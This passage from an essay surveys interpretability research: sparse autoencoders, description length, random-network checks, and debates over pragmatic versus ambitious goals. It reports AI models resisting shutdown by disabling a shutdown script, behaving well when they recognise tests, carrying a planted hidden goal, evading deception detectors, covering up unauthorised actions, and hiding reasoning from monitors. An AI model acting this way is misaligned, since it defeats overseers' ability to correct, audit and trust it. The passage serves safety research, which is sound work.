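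In other cases the copy did better than the original. Such a copy could easily mislead someone, because it follows a general rule more consistently than the model does. A team studying this kind of copy of the message filter might conclude that the filter recognises every request of a certain type, when the real filter misses the unusual ones. Comparing the two on ordinary messages would not reveal the error. Friedman and colleagues could see the mismatch between copy and original only because they had planned how the test data would differ from the training data.

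### Sparse autoencoders and the preference for few features

Researchers must also choose which features to describe a model with before they can explain how those features interact. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. For each set of activations x, it finds an approximation

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature and each z measures how active that feature is. The dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, but nearly all the z values are zero for any given input. Training minimises

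reconstruction error + λ × penalty on active features

where a larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. (Some versions simply allow a fixed number.)

This penalty applies a preference for parsimony to each input separately. Researchers adopted it because they expect each input to involve only a few concepts, and because a short list of active features is easier to read. But the penalty doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features is enough, with two active for a blue square, but a dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, needs only one active feature. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

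Larger dictionaries also divide features into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for base64, an encoding that programs use to write data as ordinary characters, split in a larger dictionary into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Both dictionaries are readable, so readability doesn't show which one contains the model's own units.

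Leask and colleagues looked for a complete set of indivisible units. To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and measured whether the reconstruction improved. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, they found 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding such features usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information, not just described it more coarsely.

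To test whether features could be divided further, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from a larger dictionary. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into ones for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the original from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the decompositions leave out a lot, because the second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation in the directions.

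### Do dictionaries converge?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and reported the results in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same. If the model had one true set of features, each training run should have found it. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses.

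Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of true features. They prove that if activations are exactly sparse combinations of basic features, and those features occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can be as economical. Any smaller dictionary that describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. They imagine someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, that person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and so would save nothing.

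This argument for simplicity is stronger than most because it gives conditions under which the simplest description is also the true one. But it assumes that the basic features exist, which is the point in dispute, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove this. They therefore tested the theory's prediction that common features should reappear in every larger dictionary. In two models that turn texts into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all the larger dictionaries, which had up to 131,072 features. Some broad features that had split also returned as dictionaries grew, as the theory predicts.

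These results are compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found. The smaller dictionaries mostly contain common features, while a dictionary of 131,000 has room for many rare ones, which may be much less stable. The two studies also used different kinds of model. A feature that keeps reappearing is more likely to reflect something real about the activations than one that only has a clear label, though this doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

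### Counting bits instead of active features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing dictionaries by description length, because the number of active features is only part of the cost of a description. If k features are active out of a dictionary of D, the cost for one token is at most about

k × (B + log₂ D) bits

where B is the number of bits needed to say how active a feature is, and log₂ D is the number needed to say which feature it is. A GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 features, 65 active at a time and B equal to 7, costs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly costs 5,376.

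At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. It would be perfectly sparse, with only one feature active for each text, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms instead of adding them.) By the formula, this dictionary needs fewer bits than sending the activations directly but more than the ordinary dictionary. The comparison somewhat favors the ordinary dictionary, because it loses about 7% of the variation in the activations while the alternatives lose nothing.

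Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose "blue" and "square" each apply to 10% of inputs. One dictionary has a feature for each. Another has three features, for blue things that aren't square, squares that aren't blue, and blue squares. The cost of each feature follows the formula used earlier for the message filter's exceptions:

| | Blue squares are 1% of inputs | Blue squares are 8% of inputs |
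|---|---|---|
| Two features: average number active | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two features: bits per input | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Three features: average number active | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Three features: bits per input | 0.954 | 0.685 |

The three-feature dictionary is always sparser. By description length, it is better only when blue and square often occur together.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing dictionaries that had the same reconstruction error. The dictionary that gave the shortest description contained pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Sparser dictionaries contained nearly whole digits, and denser ones contained small fragments. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the same principle to image models and finds that grouping features in blocks of two to four gives shorter descriptions than treating each separately.

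The strokes seem a better set of parts than memorised digits. But the method favours features that match patterns in the data, and the model may not divide its work the same way. If nearly every blue thing in the data were a square, the shortest description would merge blue and square into one feature, even if the model had separate mechanisms for colour and shape. An intervention that changed only the colour could reveal the separate mechanisms.

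### Readable features in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that appeared related to the people's emotions, because it tested so many points in the scan that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to neural networks. If a method finds an equally good explanation for a network with random weights, its explanation of the trained network is not evidence of anything that network learned.

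In one test, the researchers trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the probes did much better than chance. But when the researchers repeated the test on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, they could not statistically distinguish the trained model's results from those of the random copies at any layer. Random layers preserve a lot of information about which words a review contains, and those words often indicate whether the review is positive.

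*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on sparse autoencoders, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As in the experiment with children's stories, the researchers scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted what activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. When the researchers replaced each word's representation with new random noise every time the word appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The readable features therefore seem to come largely from the text.

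Still, features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores don't capture this difference, and they don't deny that some features reflect what a model has learned. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is very easy to describe, so a preference for neat descriptions could lead researchers to favour the features that reveal least about training.

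Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but restricted what the autoencoders could learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for readability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts in the model, while ordinary ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves some room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

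Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations. One recovered 43% of the true features, but the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. The results don't show whether the features are useful in practice.

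A random comparison can be too easy to pass. In another experiment, Yavuz chose 12 neurons in a small model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But when he replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were almost the same for every question, so he had no evidence that they carried information about a particular capital.

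## What interpretability researchers recommend and what has worked in practice

Interpretability researchers know that an explanation can easily pass a weak test, but they disagree about what to do. Some want better standards for judging explanations, and some want explanations complete enough to pass much stricter tests. Others prefer to judge methods by how well they work on practical tasks. Critics of the whole approach think large models are too complex for neat explanations of their parts.

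### Simplicity as an explanatory virtue

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with the permutation networks, which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues explained in incompatible ways. They argue that without shared criteria, researchers who face such a choice can only suspend judgement or follow their own preferences. They propose about a dozen "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which they define as properties that reliably indicate truth. The three they consider most important are simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, which means that an explanation succeeds on data nobody had when it was devised.

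The physicist David Deutsch proposed that good explanations are hard to vary, and illustrated this with explanations of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter visits the underworld. A storyteller could replace Demeter with another god and still predict one winter a year. In the modern explanation, the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year. Changing the details of that explanation would change its predictions, including the correct prediction that Australia has summer during the Greek winter.

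Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the idea as a formula:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E assigns to the observed data, and k(E) is the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. If both terms are in bits, the score is the two-part description length with the sign reversed, so the formula has the same strengths and weaknesses as that method.

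For example, suppose that adding a 15-bit rule to the single rule about explosives would reduce its errors from 10% to 9.5%. With 200 messages, the addition would shorten the list of exceptions by only about 3 bits, less than the 15 bits it adds, so it would lower the score. With 10,000 messages, it would save about 161 bits and raise the score, so the single rule would no longer be hard to vary. A local maximum also only has to score higher than its close neighbours, so two very different explanations could both be hard to vary, and at least one of them would be wrong.

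### Whether the virtues indicate truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that simplicity indicates truth and don't try to show it. By their definition, every virtue is a sign of truth, so calling simplicity a virtue assumes that it indicates truth. For a defence, they refer readers to a book by the philosopher Samuel Schindler, and they cite Swinburne's view that simplicity is evidence for truth. They don't test whether simpler explanations of neural networks are correct more often.

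One of their examples also overstates the case for simplicity. They contrast Ptolemy's many circles with a "Copernican" theory in which the planets move around the Sun in ellipses, and say people should prefer the second because it is simpler, even though both could fit the data. But Copernicus used circles. Kepler later replaced them with ellipses, which astronomers accepted largely because they gave better predictions.

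There is a much stronger case for treating fruitfulness as a sign of truth than for treating elegance as one. By Bayes' theorem, a successful prediction supports an explanation whenever rival explanations made that result less likely, regardless of how simple or complicated the explanations are.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity. They also grade four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account:

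| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs or activations into clusters | Gives testable predictions, and researchers can make it simpler by using fewer clusters | Describes no causal steps, and unusual inputs may not fit |
| Sparse autoencoders | Researchers check accuracy, sparsity and performance on new data | Some features hardly affect the model's output, and researchers often enlarge dictionaries without a clear reason |
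| Circuits | Researchers test them by intervening on the model | Researchers usually explain each task separately, without general laws |
| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity directly | Nobody knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

Compact proofs do best overall. A proof checks the explanation against the network's weights, so the main advantage of compact proofs doesn't depend on simplicity being a sign of truth. (Jaburi also worked on the study that used them to compare explanations of permutation networks.)

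### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao (2025), who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should still try to understand neural networks completely. This is his personal opinion. He compares most current methods to finding a bug by making a program print a few values at a time, whereas a debugger lets the programmer watch the program run and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks full understanding would help most when researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour which of two hypotheses is true, for instance about whether it is scheming against its developers.

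He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. If engineers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares a 2022 circuit from GPT-2 with circuits from his team's sparse models. The GPT-2 circuit, which identifies indirect objects, contains 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the multilayer perceptrons unexplained. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. His team also tested its circuits slightly more strictly, replacing everything outside them with averages over all kinds of training text, not just sentences from the same task.

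Gao acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because his team trained new models to be interpretable while the earlier researchers explained an existing one. Another reason for caution is that, in Drori's experiments, a search for the smallest circuit often found rules that the full model didn't use.

Gao wants researchers to test an explanation, even when the circuit is small, by replacing the model's activations with the values the explanation predicts and checking whether the model still works as well. On the strictest tests of this kind that he and his colleagues can think of, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress. The result also suggests that today's neat explanations leave out much of what models need.

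More recent work by the company Goodfire supports Gao's optimism. The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises it. Goodfire studied models that activate only some of their neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and most neurons seemed to be active in one kind of context for one reason. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this also applies to those companies' models, whose designs are secret. Safety researchers also want to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and an average over ordinary text provides little evidence about those situations.

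### Objections to the ambitious view

One critic who replied to Gao thinks full understanding is impossible because a large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Studying only the details relevant to one question doesn't solve this, because to be certain of the answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model could change it. Backup components, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones, make this hard in practice too. The critic still supports most of the research Gao recommends and objects mainly to the goal of full understanding.

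Another reply, in defense of Gao, is that more modest methods stop working when companies rely on them too much. Suppose a company has a detector for deceptive thoughts and trains its model until the detector no longer flags anything. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way the detector misses. Engineers who understood what caused the deception could try to remove it at the source.

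A more modest argument for proposing neat mechanisms is that researchers can test them and learn from their failures, even though any specific account of a large model is probably wrong. "It works in some stranger way" is nearly always more likely to be right, but it doesn't predict the results of any experiment. If several different mechanisms lead to the same prediction, that prediction deserves more confidence than any one of the mechanisms.

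This is a good argument for using simple mechanisms to plan research. It is a reason to trust a shared prediction only if the mechanisms don't also share a mistake. For example, several accounts of the message filter might all predict that it is safe because the people who proposed them all assumed it has no hidden triggers.

### Judging methods by practical tasks

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but was disappointed by how little progress it and others had made. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues recommend judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. For example, a team might try to discover a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, or predict which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Nanda and colleagues advise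 trying the simplest methods first and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

The DeepMind team thinks networks have some legible structure, which shows the main influences on their behaviour, and a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics" that also affect performance. They think interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the legible part and has made little progress on the rest. If the message filter were like this, the single rule would describe a real influence on its decisions but miss the 10% of cases that depend on other things. The team accepts such incomplete understanding if it helps with the task.

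They also admit that interpretability researchers, including themselves, are biased towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. In one project they avoided this by starting with the easiest method, reading the model's written reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The team found from its reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing shutdown came before everything else, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

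The explanation was simple, but the evidence for it was the change in the model's behaviour. The explanation may not apply to other models. A separate group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that major discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should work this way, but thinks too many already do because they enjoy it most. The team recommends exploring freely for a limited time, often about two weeks, and then checking whether the results help with some task.

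### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

Earlier in 2025, the DeepMind group tested one practical advantage that people expected from neat descriptions. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in messages to a language model. Some messages contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The hardest test used kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data.

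The standard classifier was a linear probe, which calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + c

from the model's activations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and reports harmful intent if the score is high enough. Training sets the weights w and the constant c. A dense probe uses all the activations, of which there are usually thousands. The alternative was to use a few readable features from a sparse autoencoder. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to rely less on accidental patterns in the training messages, and therefore to do better on new jailbreaks. Their reasoning was much like the usual argument that simpler models overfit less.

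The dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training messages. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of message but did clearly worse than the dense probe on new ones. Training the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

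Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested classifiers on many more datasets and under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. On average, ordinary linear probes did better than probes on autoencoder features in all four conditions. The autoencoders had at first seemed useful for finding faults in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results. In a post about this work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that an autoencoder's reconstruction error may be a poor guide to its usefulness.

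Sparse autoencoders were also not competitive at either task in AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025. The tasks are detecting a concept in a model's activations and steering what the model writes towards that concept. Asking the model to write about the concept worked best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods was to average the activations for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it.

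These results are good evidence that a sparse, readable description of activations does not automatically make tools more reliable. They are weaker evidence about simplicity in general, because a linear probe is simple too. It uses thousands of weights, but it looks for one direction in the activations and does so in one step. The DeepMind team mentions one exception, a study in which autoencoder features were better at detecting personal information in text, although not when all the text was in English.

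### Audits where interpretability helped

Interpretability was more successful in some audits, where researchers look for unwanted behaviour before a company releases a model. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, so it might have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

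Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tested whether the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. They found a direction in the activations that was associated with recognising a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This explanation is very simple, and it correctly predicted the effect of an intervention. Sparse autoencoders did no better here than ordinary steering, which adds or subtracts a direction found by comparing two sets of activations. Researchers had hoped the autoencoders would provide cleaner directions for such work.

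In another experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, some with help from sparse autoencoders. The DeepMind team praises this work but notes that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the auditors had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents. Such documents might not exist in a real audit.

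Sparse autoencoders have also revealed features that researchers were not looking for, such as ones that indicate whether a model knows about a person or place. A related method showed a model planning ahead. The DeepMind team concludes that autoencoders are useful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they want to study usually do better to collect examples of it and use simpler tools. The case for using elegance to choose what to investigate is similar, since a readable feature can suggest a hypothesis to test with other methods.

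### Whether large models are too complex

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* against searching for neat mechanisms in language models. They compare the models to the weather and the human mind, in which enormous numbers of parts influence one another weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain behaviour neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own small decisions, such as why they chose one parking space over the next.

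Their argument about size is more precise. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work comfortably with an explanation of perhaps a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If a description that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point in 2018, when he said that if simple rules could recognise pedestrians in images, the problem would have been solved long ago.

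This argument is strong against a short and complete explanation of a large model, but much weaker against a short explanation of one behaviour. For example, OpenAI's sparse model chooses a closing quotation mark with a circuit of nine connections, a small part of the whole model. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that compression tends to remove unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

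They support their case with a list of disappointing results. Starting in 2015, researchers made images that strongly activated single neurons in image classifiers, but many neurons responded to unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a model's decision, but a 2020 paper found that some maps hardly changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used for one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

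Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". They wrote this in May 2025, before the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it now looks too harsh. They also suggest that the field attracts researchers with "neat aesthetic tastes". That may well be true, and the DeepMind team says something similar about itself, but researchers' reasons for liking a method are not evidence of whether it works.

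Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing the steps that produce them. Hendrycks helped develop it and has used it to make models more honest and harder to attack. The steering in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit is another example. These explanations can be extremely simple, since one direction in that activity may be enough to describe a tendency such as honesty. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore expect to find useful regularities at a higher level, even though they reject neat accounts of small parts.

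### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from seeking complete explanations. For years it mainly tried to break models into understandable components and describe how the components work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

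This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey mostly emphasises how urgent the practical problems have become. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to this. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

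The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though the team says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that these tools can describe thoughts the model never had, and that users can't tell which part of the activity led to which words. People may be particularly inclined to believe the translations because fluent sentences are easy to understand.

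Two of the groups that worked hardest on complete explanations have now decided that incomplete ones are a better use of their time. Their change of priorities is not evidence that models have no simple mechanisms, since a team can abandon a goal because it would take too long. Lindsey's team also still does some basic research.

### What usefulness shows about truth

A method can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as Ptolemy's astronomy shows. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, subtracting a direction changed the model's behaviour, but the direction may represent more than the recognition of tests. If it also carried information related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but thinks researchers should check for it.

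A method's success is stronger evidence for an explanation when the method would have been less likely to work if the explanation were false. Suppose a method has a 90% chance of working if the explanation is true and an 80% chance if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, success multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by only 90/80, or about 1.1. If the method had a 5% chance of working when the explanation was false, success would multiply the odds by 18.

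Comparisons with simple methods matter even to people who care only about truth. A dense probe detects harmful messages almost perfectly without explaining how the model recognises them, so matching its accuracy is little evidence for a neat explanation. The prediction that a sparse model would close a long nested list with too few brackets was much better evidence, because few people would have expected that mistake without knowing the circuit.

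Failure at a practical task can be misleading too. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes did worse on new jailbreaks when they used an autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations. The reconstruction had therefore lost some relevant information, which would make detection worse even if every feature in the autoencoder's dictionary were real.

Researchers can also over-optimize for the task they have chosen. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the DeepMind team's proposals, describes this as the proposals' main risk. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now", which could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more subtly.

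Some practical tasks test understanding more directly than others. The DeepMind team counts predicting the effect of an intervention as a proxy task, as long as the result could prove the researcher wrong. For the message filter, one team might build a monitor that catches most of the dangerous requests the filter lets through. Another might use its explanation to write new requests, predict which ones the filter will miss, and test them. The second team would learn more about whether its explanation is true, though the first may have the more useful product.
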